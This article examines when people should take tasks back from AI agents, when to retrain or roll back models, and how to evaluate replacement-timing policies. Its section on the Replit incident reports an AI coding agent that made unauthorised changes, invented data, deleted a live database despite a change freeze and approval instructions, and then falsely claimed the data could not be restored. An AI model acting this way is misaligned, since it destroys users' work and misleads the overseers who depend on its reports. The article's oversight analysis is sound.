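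After the first incident, the person would stay in charge for 41 minutes and save 52 minutes of repairs, a gain of 11 minutes. After the second, the person would stay in charge for 76 minutes and save 121, a gain of 45 minutes. If taking the task and giving it back each require 10 minutes, or 20 in total, the person should take over only after the second incident.

This conclusion depends on how well the person checks the work and how quickly they notice the incident. If checking prevents only half of the extra incidents, the gain after the second incident falls from 45 minutes to less than two minutes, too little to justify the 20 minutes that switching takes. Noticing the second incident an hour late has the same effect, because by then half of the extra risk has passed.

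The person may also fail to step in. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) divides the burden of a takeover by the probability that the person goes through with it. If a takeover needs 10 minutes of attention and the person follows through half the time, it must save at least 20 minutes to be worthwhile. In the model, a handoff is certain if the machine requests it and the person agrees. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on keeping a drone at a set altitude, but have not yet measured the probability that real operators follow through.

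### A model with checking and switching

Yan and colleagues study a more general version of the problem. A project runs for eight units of time in one of two modes:

- In human-directed mode, the person decides how much productive work to do and how much effort to put into checking. AI suggestions still enter the work, so incidents remain possible.
- In autonomous mode, a fixed AI policy decides how much work to do, with almost no checking. This policy ignores the risk of incidents, and action incidents distort its decisions for a while afterwards.

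Checking effort, e, ranges from 0 to 1 and multiplies the extra incident rate by 1 − e. Full effort (e = 1) removes all the clustering but leaves the baseline incidents. Without checking, each incident leads directly to about half a further incident on average.

The supervisor tries to maximise:

Value = final quality + progress along the way − operating costs − instability − switching costs

Human-directed mode has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, compared with 1.5 for autonomous mode, and both cost more as the workload grows. Checking adds a further cost, and each switch costs 0.2. The instability term penalises sudden losses and unpredictable changes in quality, which are larger when the incident rate is high.

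The supervisor does not choose the exact moment of a switch, only its rate, which can be at most 4 per unit of time. At a rate of 2, the average wait is half a unit. If the supervisor knows everything about the project, the best rate is:

(value in the other mode − value in the current mode − 0.20) / 0.30

If this is negative, the supervisor should not switch. If human-directed mode is worth 0.5 more than autonomous mode, for example, the best takeover rate is 1, which gives an average wait of one time unit. If the values of the two modes differ by less than 0.2, whoever has control should keep it, so that the task doesn't pass back and forth whenever the risk changes slightly.

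### Results of the simulations

In practice, the supervisor knows the project's quality and the history of incidents but not the true risk. Yan and colleagues trained a policy for this situation with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. To help it remember incidents, they gave it numbers that rise sharply after each incident and then decay at different rates. They tested the policy on 4,096 simulated runs from each starting mode.

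| Policy | Value, starting in autonomous mode | Value, starting in human-directed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without incident memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Always autonomous | −98.1 | – |
| Always human-directed | – | −96.0 |

The policy with memory did better than never switching, whichever mode it started in. The values are negative mainly because of the instability penalty. With the published settings, every policy loses at least 64 points to this penalty, since even perfect checking leaves some incidents and ordinary variation. The policy with full information is a better benchmark. Starting in autonomous mode, switching could gain about 4.9 points over leaving the AI in control, and the learned policy gained 4.5 of that.

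Without incident memory, the learned policy did worse than always leaving the person in charge. But the benefit of memory depended on the training method, since adding it to two other standard methods, SAC and DDPG, made their results slightly worse. Yan and colleagues report one selected training run for each method, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

They then trained new policies with different amounts of clustering, human costs and switching fees.

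| Setting | Time in human-directed mode, autonomous start | Time in human-directed mode, human start | Incidents per run, autonomous start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% | 5.40 |
| Clustering × 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.59 |
| Clustering × 1.5 | 73.6% | 98.1% | 5.13 |
| Fixed human cost × 0.75 | 76.0% | 99.6% | 5.05 |
| Fixed human cost × 1.25 | 13.7% | 19.1% | 6.20 |
| Switching fee × 0.5 | 45.4% | 58.1% | 5.44 |
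| Switching fee × 2 | 43.0% | 82.5% | 5.53 |

The person hardly ever takes over when incidents cluster weakly. As clustering gets stronger, the person is in control much more, which slightly reduces the number of incidents. An operator who looked only at that number could therefore conclude that the risk had fallen and supervision was no longer needed.

The fixed cost of human control matters just as much. Raising it from 25% below the baseline to 25% above cuts the share of time under human control from 76% to 14%. The two modes have similar overall value in this simulation, so a small change in cost can reverse the choice between them. An operator in a similar position would need a good estimate of the cost of supervision, although choosing the wrong mode would do less harm when the two are nearly equal in value.

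Doubling the switching penalty tends to keep control with whoever had it at the start. If the person starts in control, human control rises from 58% to 83%. If the AI does, human control falls slightly. Halving the penalty has little effect. When the AI started in control, the policy trained with the lower penalty scored slightly worse than the baseline policy (−93.7 against −93.6), although it could have made the same choices and incurred smaller penalties. Differences this small probably come from imperfect training.

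### Can people check well enough?

The simulation assumes that checking weakens clusters, so it cannot be evidence that checking works. Yan and colleagues cite research in which outside feedback, including from people, helped models repair code. This gives the assumption some support but doesn't show how much a supervisor's checking reduces later incidents.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise coding agents. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended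 to approve more actions without looking closely.

The sample was not representative, and the answers describe habits rather than measured errors. But they suggest that checking during an hour of human control may be much less effective than the model assumes. In the worked example, halving the effect of checking made the takeover a waste of time.

### Can people notice incidents in time?

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident immediately. In the coding sessions, the researchers identified incidents afterwards, sometimes with evidence that appeared only later in the session, so a supervisor at the time might have noticed nothing wrong.

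A delay in taking a task back matters because the extra risk after an error may be brief. In the model fitted to the coding sessions, even the slowest-fading effect shrinks by about 96% within ten minutes. The researchers fixed the rates of fading in advance, so longer effects may exist, but this model gives little reason to take a task back ten minutes after an isolated error. Yan and colleagues suggest that delays could also make sustained supervision more valuable, because incidents can accumulate before anyone reacts.

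Even after noticing an incident, the simulated supervisor cannot take over at once. If the eight units of time were eight hours, takeovers at the fastest permitted rate would take 15 minutes on average, and one in 20 would take more than 45 minutes. Yan and colleagues therefore exclude emergencies, where a person may need to override the agent immediately. They treat limits on what the agent can access as the first line of defence, and use the switching policy for the risks that remain.

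The model also does not account for the way a series of small errors in an emergency can make a disastrous one more likely. In the model, clustering makes incidents more frequent but not more severe.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. According to Tom's Hardware, by the eighth day he had complained that the agent made unauthorised changes, overwrote code and invented data, but he still seemed positive about it overall. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database.

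Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it.

Taking a task back after one failure can still prevent a larger one. If Lemkin had taken back control on the eighth day because of the invented data, the takeover would have been reactive, because he had already found an error, but proactive with respect to the deletion, which had not happened yet.

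In this case a serious failure followed smaller errors, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. People remember the earlier errors because the agent went on to delete a database, while many other agents invent data and never delete one. To judge a policy of taking over after such errors, an operator would also need to know how many takeovers it would cause in projects where nothing worse was going to happen.

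Preventing this deletion also didn't require predicting it. The agent was working on development but could change the production database, the one in live use. After the incident, Replit's chief executive said the company was automatically separating the development and production databases, improving its tools for restoring data, and building a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. With the databases separated, the agent could have made the same mistake without deleting live records.

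The deletion took seconds, so the last safe moment for a person to take over was just before the deletion command. Software can enforce a pause there by blocking the command until a person approves it, whereas the freeze relied on the agent to obey. Such pauses need not be frequent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models appeared to be irreversible. However, each approval is useful only if the person reads the request.

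### How often people and agents stop the work

People rarely interrupt a coding agent while it is working. Anthropic found that new users of its agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. Experienced users also used full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

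In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They objected to the result in about 46% of turns, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

An objection is therefore a poor trigger for a takeover. If objections came independently in 46% of turns, about 21% of pairs of consecutive turns would both contain one. Many objections also concern what the user wants, rather than an error that makes further errors likely. A takeover policy would need to separate serious incidents from ordinary corrections.

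The two studies differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Users interrupted no more often in Baumann's data than in Anthropic's, so the difference must come mainly from how often the agent asked or how each study identified a question. Either way, a supervisor can't rely on the agent to ask whenever it needs help.

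Most interruptions don't lead to a person taking over the task. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 7% of interruptions were because users wanted to take the next step themselves, and another 7% were because they had enough help to continue without the agent.

Such corrections can be quick. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a user supervised agents that translated whole programs from C to Rust. Each program needed 1 to 11 interventions of about five minutes each, and the user gave instructions without writing any code. More of these interventions clarified the task than corrected agents that had gone off track. When an agent can follow a correction, a few minutes of guidance may therefore be a better first response than taking the task back.

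## When the replacement is no better

Replacing a component helps only if the replacement does the task better, and this applies equally to a person who takes a task back from an agent. The age-replacement model assumes this by treating each replacement as good as new. That is reasonable for a restarted server, but a retrained network may have new faults and, like a new chip, may be most likely to fail soon after it enters service.

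### Schedule, trigger or forecast

To keep up with changing data, an operator can retrain a model on recent data at fixed intervals or after a trigger, such as a rising error rate or an alarm from a drift detector (a program that tests whether the data have changed). The operator can also forecast how much more accurate a new model would be, and retrain when the gain is worth the cost.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into periods and add up two costs:

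Total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a week and each error costs $1. If retraining costs $100, α is 0.1, and a new model that lowers the error rate by five percentage points pays for itself in two weeks. If retraining costs $900, that takes 18 weeks, and by then the new model may be out of date too.

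If the error rate rises by a fixed amount *a* each period and retraining always returns it to its starting level, the best interval between retrainings is roughly √(2α/*a*), the same rule as for a chip that becomes obsolete. If the error rate rises one percentage point a week, the interval is 4.5 weeks when α is 0.1 and 13 weeks when α is 0.9.

Real models decline less predictably, so Regol and colleagues use data on how earlier models' performance changed over time to forecast the error rates of the current model and of future models. Their method then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of keeping the current model. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it uses a pessimistic estimate for each option, which the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

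The table shows their results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings (α = 0.1) | Total cost (α = 0.1) | Retrainings (α = 0.9) | Total cost (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| Forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Drift detector | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Schedule fitted to past data | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |

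The drift detector and the schedule triggered retraining just as often when the retraining cost was nine times as high. The forecasting method adjusted to the cost, but it retrained too rarely when the cost was low. Across a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, though its lead on one of the six was negligible.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports better results for scheduled retraining. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in service until the new one was ready. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the data changed, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

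| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-rate trigger often reacted to noise and used up most of its retrainings before the data changed. The drift detector retrained too rarely under gradual change, using only 30% of its allowance. The error-rate trigger did best when the data alternated between two patterns, but its lead over the schedule could be due to chance.

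Dasari's comparison favours schedules in one respect, because it counted no cost for retraining within the allowance. Drift detectors retrained too rarely in this test, but too often in Regol and colleagues' test when retraining was expensive. Both problems arise because drift detectors don't factor in the cost of retraining or how much it would help.

Schedules can fail too. In Dasari's simulation, a retraining couldn't start until the model from the previous one was in service. Retraining was due every 500 steps, but each new model took 520 steps to enter service, so the system skipped every other retraining.

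When the model also learned a little from each new example, no retraining policy did noticeably better than never retraining. But this was a simple linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, found that a policy that learned when to retrain flight-delay models did better than a fixed schedule, but the models were barely better than guessing.

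### When a better part makes the system worse

Even if retraining makes a model more accurate, the system that uses it may become less accurate. Wang and Machida give two examples in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*. In each, an upstream model feeds its output to a downstream model, which produces the final output.

One system finds cars in pairs of images from a left and a right camera. The upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far an object shifts sideways between the two images. The system uses this to calculate the object's distance, and the downstream model then locates the cars in three dimensions.

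| Measure | Original upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error, all distances (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Disparity error within 10 metres | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Disparity error at 10–20 metres | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Disparity error beyond 20 metres | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| 3D car detection (higher is better) | 44.75 | 42.62 |
| Car detection seen from above (higher is better) | 56.02 | 54.06 |

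The new upstream model was better on average only because it did better within 10 metres. Wang and Machida point out that cars are usually further away, where its estimates were slightly worse than the old model's. Because distance is inversely proportional to disparity, the same small disparity error also misplaces an object 40 metres away by about 16 times as much as one 10 metres away.

Wang and Machida trained the original model to minimise errors in distance and the new one, without new data, to minimise errors in disparity. They then judged both by disparity, so the apparent improvement depends partly on the choice of measure. A company could easily make the same mistake if separate teams maintain the two models and measure success differently. The loss occurred even though Wang and Machida had trained a separate downstream car detector on each upstream model's output.

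Their other system sorts sentences from the Chinese social network Weibo into eight topics. They replaced its upstream model, TextCNN, with BERT, a different kind of language model. BERT alone was slightly more accurate than TextCNN (87.3% against 86.9%), but the accuracy of the whole system fell from 92.4% to 92.1%.

A difference that small could be due to chance in training, and accuracy rose for five of the eight topics. But it fell from 91.7% to 86.0% for crime cases, even though the upstream model had become better at recognising them. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would probably miss that drop.

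Both experiments show that a better upstream model can lead to a worse result. Neither involved retraining the same model on newer data, so they can't show how often routine retraining has this effect.

### Retraining early or waiting for the output to fail

If a new upstream model can make a good final output worse, the operator has a reason to keep the old model while that output is acceptable. Wang and Machida compare two policies. Under progressive retraining, the operator replaces the upstream model once it falls below its own standard, even if the final output is still good enough. Under conservative retraining, the operator waits until the final output falls short. The progressive policy is reactive for the upstream model, whose decline the operator has already measured, but proactive for the whole system.

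A simpler version of the analysis, by Wang and Machida, in *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, makes these assumptions:

- The upstream model falls below its standard after 80 days on average, and the downstream model after 40.
- Retraining the upstream model takes 20 days on average. Retraining the downstream model takes 10 days if the upstream model is good and 100 if it is poor.
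- Retraining the upstream model while the output is good spoils the output one time in four.
- If both models are poor, retraining the upstream model restores both half the time. Otherwise it restores only the upstream model.

If the upstream model declines first while the output is still acceptable, the conservative policy takes no action until the downstream model also falls short. By then both models are poor, and restoring an acceptable output takes about 21 days on average.

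Under the progressive policy, the operator starts retraining the upstream model immediately. If this succeeds, the downstream model's next failure will usually leave the operator with only one poor model, and restoring the output will take about 11 days. But one time in four, the retraining itself causes a lapse.

The equations give the following shares of time in each state.

| State | Progressive | Conservative |
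|---|---|---|
| Both models good | 62.9% | 44.5% |
| Only the upstream model poor | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| Only the downstream model poor | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| Both models poor | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| **Availability** | **74.5%** | **72.5%** |
| **Continuity** | **49.8 days** | **55.2 days** |

Availability is the sum of the first two rows, where the output is acceptable. (The formula in Wang and Machida's later paper mistakenly has a product sign.) Continuity is the average time from the start of one lapse to the start of the next. The progressive policy gives about seven more days of acceptable service a year, but also slightly more lapses (7.3 a year instead of 6.6).

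Continuity is a misleading measure of stability because it includes the time the service is down. If retraining the downstream model took 20 days instead of 10, availability under the conservative policy would fall from 72.5% to 63.7%, while continuity would rise from 55 to 63 days. The service would be no more stable, because each spell of acceptable output would still last 40 days on average. Including downtime also explains much of Wang and Machida's finding that faster retraining raises availability but lowers continuity. A better measure is the average length of a spell of acceptable output, which is 40 days under the conservative policy and 37 under the progressive one, so some trade-off remains.

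Wang and Machida suggest favouring availability in predictive maintenance, where occasional drops in accuracy are tolerable, and continuity in patient care. With the values above, the conservative policy is better on both measures if retraining the upstream model spoils a good output more than about two-thirds of the time, or if retraining the downstream model takes longer than about 17 days.

Wang and Machida assumed these values because they found no data on how quickly such models decline. They also assumed that a poor upstream model doesn't make the downstream model decline faster. In a real car, worse distance estimates would probably affect detection, which would strengthen the case for retraining early.

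### People as weak fallbacks

A person can also do worse than the component they replace. A driver may not be ready to take over, and even a skilled and attentive person is a weak fallback if too many requests arrive at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But a surge in confirmation requests delayed the replies, and taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service until the next day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number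 of disabled lights. An article from Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

Each request passes one decision to a person before anything has gone wrong, which works well as long as someone is free to answer. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 10. If 30 a minute arrive instead, 600 requests will be waiting after an hour, and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front of the queue. Adding staff in proportion to the number of cars doesn't solve this, because one event can make the whole fleet request help at once.

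People may also lose skills that they no longer practise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured this loss. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. If lost skill caused that fall, a hospital that switched off its AI would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100 than it did before introducing it. But the study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

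A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their detection rate hadn't risen while they used the AI, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. Until there is better evidence, an operator should measure how well the fallback performs now, because results from before the AI was in use may be out of date.

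### Testing a new model before relying on it

An operator can test a new model by running it beside the old one without using the new model's outputs. The operator can also release it gradually, giving it a small share of the work before it takes over the rest. If the new model does worse, the operator can roll back to the old one.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested gradual release with rollback on 13 data streams. The test had three steps:

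1. The new model handles a fifth of the inputs until the system knows the correct answers for 300 of them.
2. If it isn't clearly worse than the old model, it handles all inputs until another 600 correct answers are available. The old model runs alongside for comparison.
3. The new model stays only if it has done sufficiently better. Otherwise the old one returns.

Each correct answer arrived 800 inputs late, so the whole test took about 3,700 inputs. The researchers scored each policy by its correct predictions minus its penalties. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, adding the test to a system that retrained at every drift alarm lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On data about forest types, the test led to about 57 rollbacks per run and lowered the score by about 5%.

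Rollback did badly partly because the old model was also declining, so returning to it was not safe. Even on a stream with subtly corrupted data, where rollback should have been most useful, the researchers' full system scored 8% lower than retraining at every alarm without a test. More caution did help when each retraining counted heavily against the score. On four streams, the full system, which also waited for evidence of lost accuracy before retraining, did better than retraining on a fixed schedule, at every alarm or never. This held on all four when one retraining counted as much as roughly 240 to 960 wrong predictions.

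This scoring treats all errors as equally harmful, so it can't show the benefit of stopping a new model that would occasionally do something disastrous.

To see what testing adds to c_p, suppose one retraining costs as much as 100 wrong predictions, and the next retraining is due after 10,000 predictions. The new model is five percentage points either more or less accurate than the old one. Rollback costs a fifth as much as retraining, as Sadeghian and colleagues assume. In a trial run, the system waits for the correct answers to 300 inputs, then compares the two models on them.

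| Precaution | Added cost if the new model is better | Added cost if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run beside the old model | 55 errors, plus the computing for a second model | Only the computing |
| Gradual release | 92 errors | 23 errors |
| Rollback | Storage for the old model | 20 errors' worth |

The errors in the middle column come from delay, because the old model still makes most or all of the predictions during the test. Releasing a worse model without any test would cause 500 extra errors before the next retraining. Gradual release with rollback reduces that to 43, so it is worthwhile if more than about 17% of new models are worse. If the next retraining were due after only 5,000 predictions, the threshold would be 31%, because a worse model would cause fewer errors before it was replaced. Testing is therefore less worthwhile when retraining is cheap and frequent.

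The test can also reject good models. If it rejected one in ten of them, the threshold would rise from 17% to about 22%. Rejections also increase c_p. If only half of all new models pass, the operator pays for two retrainings for each model that enters service.

In this example, a trial run is more efficient than gradual release because the system can compare both models on every input. A trial run works well for a model that predicts electricity prices, because the actual price becomes known whichever model is in use. It is less informative for a model that drives a car, because other drivers react to what the car actually does. Gradual release is needed to learn how they respond, though a trial run beforehand can still catch the worst models.

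For a system like Wang and Machida's, the trial has to run the new upstream model with a retrained downstream model and score the final output. Scoring near and distant cars separately, or each topic separately, can reveal losses that don't show up in an average. The trial adds the cost of retraining the downstream model to c_p, even when the results favor keeping the old pair.

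## How a timing policy can be tested

A trial run can show that a new model is better than the old one, but not that the operator replaced the old one at the right time, because no one observes when the old one would have failed. This problem is called censoring. For example, a workshop that replaces a working camera at 300 hours knows only that the camera would have lasted longer than that.

### Estimating lifetimes from incomplete records

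Leaving out the censored lifetimes makes components look less durable than they are. In NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, ten units failed after 54 to 386 hours, and another ten were still working when removed at 500 hours. The ten failure times average 277 hours, although half the units lasted more than 500. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026) point out in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* that an operator who uses only complete lifetimes tends to replace components too often. Counting the removal of a working component as a failure also underestimates survival.

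The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both mistakes by counting each component for as long as it stayed in service. If n_j components are in service just before time t_j and d_j of them fail at that time, the estimated chance of surviving to time t is:

Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − d_j / n_j) over all failure times t_j up to t

ReliaSoft's *Kaplan-Meier for Multiple Censored Data* takes an example with 300 units from a textbook by Meeker and Escobar.

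| Year | In service at the start | Failed | Removed while working | Chance of surviving the year | Chance of surviving since new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 4 | 99 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 197 | 5 | 95 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 97 | 2 | 95 | 97.9% | 94.2% |

The estimated chance of failing within three years is 5.8%. Dividing the 11 failures by 300 units gives 3.7%, which is too low because most units left before the third year.

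The estimator assumes that removal is unrelated to the risk of failure, which is true when modules are removed on a fixed schedule but not when they are removed because of a forecast. Suppose 10 of 100 modules are about to fail, and a good forecast leads the operator to remove eight of them before the other two fail. The estimator treats the eight as average modules and puts the chance of failure at about 2% instead of 10%. A better forecast would lower this estimate further, making the forecast appear less necessary.

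Hidden faults provide even less information, because a check shows only whether a fault has occurred, not when. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates lifetimes from such checks. In its simulated example, a firm inspects each of 150 defibrillators once, when it is two, four or six months old. The method assumes that the hazard never falls with age, but it doesn't require a particular formula for the lifetime.

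### Two hazards that fit the same count

Suppose an operator puts 100 modules into service, five fail before 30 hours, and the operator replaces the rest at 30 hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of a module's chance of surviving 30 hours is 95%. The engineering site Accendo Reliability notes that this estimate is undefined beyond the last observation. To choose a replacement age above 30 hours, the operator has to assume how the hazard rate behaves after that point.

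A constant hazard of 0.0017 per hour fits the count, and so does a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and a scale of about 132 hours. The table uses an assumed cost of 1 for a planned replacement and 10 for a failure.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 30 hours, out of 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean life | 585 hours | 117 hours |
| Cost per hour when replacing at 30 hours | 0.050 | 0.049 |
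| Best policy | Never replace early | Replace at about 45 hours |
| Cost per hour under the best policy | 0.017 | 0.046 |

The operator's accounts can't show whether the hazard is constant or the lifetime is Weibull, because the present schedule costs almost the same in both cases. But a wrong guess is expensive. If the hazard is constant, replacing at 45 hours costs more than twice as much as never replacing early. If the lifetime is Weibull, never replacing early costs 86% more than replacing at 45 hours.

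The times of the five failures would help a little. About half of them should come after 15 hours under a constant hazard, compared with three-quarters under the Weibull distribution. The chance that at least four of the five come after 15 hours is 18% in the first case and 62% in the second, so that result would be weak evidence for the Weibull distribution. The operator would typically need failure times from 200 to 300 modules for the evidence to favour the right hazard by 20 to 1.

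Letting some modules run longer is much more informative. Suppose the operator leaves 20 of the survivors in service until they fail or reach 100 hours. About two should fail if the hazard is constant, and about eight if the lifetime is Weibull. An operator who concludes that the lifetime is Weibull when five or more fail, and that the hazard is constant otherwise, will be right at least 93% of the time, whichever is true.

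The trial gains this information by allowing extra failures. If the lifetime is Weibull, the trial costs more than keeping to the 30-hour schedule, by about the cost of 17 planned replacements. If the hazard is constant, it saves about the cost of 45, because the old schedule was wasteful. *Cost benefits of postponing time-based maintenance under lifetime distribution uncertainty* (De Jonge, Dijkstra and Romeijnders, 2015) finds that postponing replacement raises costs at first but reduces uncertainty much faster, which allows better decisions later.

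Testing a long interval also provides evidence about every shorter one. A module that fails at 70 hours would have lasted through a 30-hour or 60-hour schedule, but removing a module at 30 hours doesn't show whether it would have lasted longer. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni use this to speed up their search for the best interval.

### What the usual measures hide

Cost per hour combines failures and early replacements in one figure, but it is easy to calculate wrongly. Suppose one module fails after 10 hours at a cost of 10 units, and the operator replaces another after 100 hours at a cost of 1. The correct figure is the total cost divided by the total hours, which is 11 units over 110 hours, or 0.1 per hour. Averaging the two modules' separate rates, 1 and 0.01, gives about 0.5, because the short life then counts as much as the long one. Even a correct figure can hide rare disasters and harm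 to third parties.

A test of a timing policy needs to count needless handoffs as well as missed failures, which are the natural measure of safety. Either count alone can mislead, since a car that hands over control every minute will miss very few failures and one that never hands over will make no needless handoffs. Needless handoffs are harder to count because, after a takeover, no one can observe whether the car would have failed, just as no one can observe when a replaced component would have failed.

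Average warning time can make the worse policy look better. Suppose that, out of ten failures, one policy warns the driver 12 seconds before nine of them, and another warns the driver 30 seconds before only the three slowest. The second policy has the longer average because the average leaves out the seven failures it missed. If the driver needs 10 seconds, a better measure is the share of all failures with at least 10 seconds' warning, which is 90% for the first policy and 30% for the second.

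### Comparison with a perfect policy

Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, compare a policy with one that knows exactly when each component will fail and replaces it at the last opportunity before then. Their measure is:

M = (R − R_perfect) / R_perfect

Here R is the policy's long-run cost per unit of time, and R_perfect is the perfect policy's. An M of zero means the policy did as well as one with perfect foresight.

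The test used simulated jet engines that an operator could replace every 10 flights, with a failure costing ten times as much as a planned replacement. Under one rule, the operator replaced an engine when its predicted chance of failing before the next opportunity reached 10%. This rule had an M of 1.62% on 20 test engines, compared with 4.76% for a more elaborate rule that also put a price on unused engine life.

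No engine failed under either rule. The 20 engines would have made 4,400 flights with perfect foresight, compared with 4,330 under the simple rule and 4,200 under the elaborate rule. The entire gap between the two rules arose because the elaborate rule replaced 13 engines one step earlier. A single failure would have raised the simple rule's M to nearly 50%, and zero failures in 20 engines is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The ranking of the two rules is therefore uncertain. In a larger simulation with 2,000 components, the elaborate rule did better at most cost ratios.

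*Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) later used the same measure to study how much data a policy needs. A replacement threshold tuned on only ten failure histories could be substantially worse than the untuned one. With so few failures, a wide range of thresholds gets the same score, so the data can't identify the best one. The wrong choice can be expensive. In an example from Kamariotis and colleagues, where a failure costs 100 times as much as a planned replacement, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.9 let 2 of 80 engines fail, which would multiply the total cost by about 3.5.

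Perfect foresight can be too demanding a standard. In the Weibull example, replacing every module just before it failed would cost 0.0085 per hour. The 45-hour schedule costs 0.046, so its M is about 440%, although no other fixed replacement age would do better. Moradi and colleagues use a more attainable benchmark, an operator who knows how fast each component tends to wear but not exactly when it will fail.

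M also requires components that run until they fail, and failures that the operator notices at once. Few operators of AI systems have records of such failures, and operators don't notice hidden faults at once.

### Five ways to test a policy

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Whether the system responds to a known fault in time | How often such faults occur |
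| Simulation | Long-run costs under assumed hazards | Whether the assumptions are right |
| Replay of logs | When the policy would have acted | What would have happened next |
| Running on in isolation | How long a removed component would have lasted | Failures that arise only in real use |
| Randomised replacement times | The full effect of acting earlier or later | Rare failures, unless the trial is very large |

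In fault injection, a tester deliberately creates a fault and so knows when it began. The simulated jet engines start healthy and are then given a fault that grows until they fail. For a perception module, the tester might change the network's weights, as in the study of regular restarts, or delay the camera's images. The test can show whether a restart removes the fault and whether the fallback starts in time. But testers choose which faults to inject, and a policy that works for those may not work for others.

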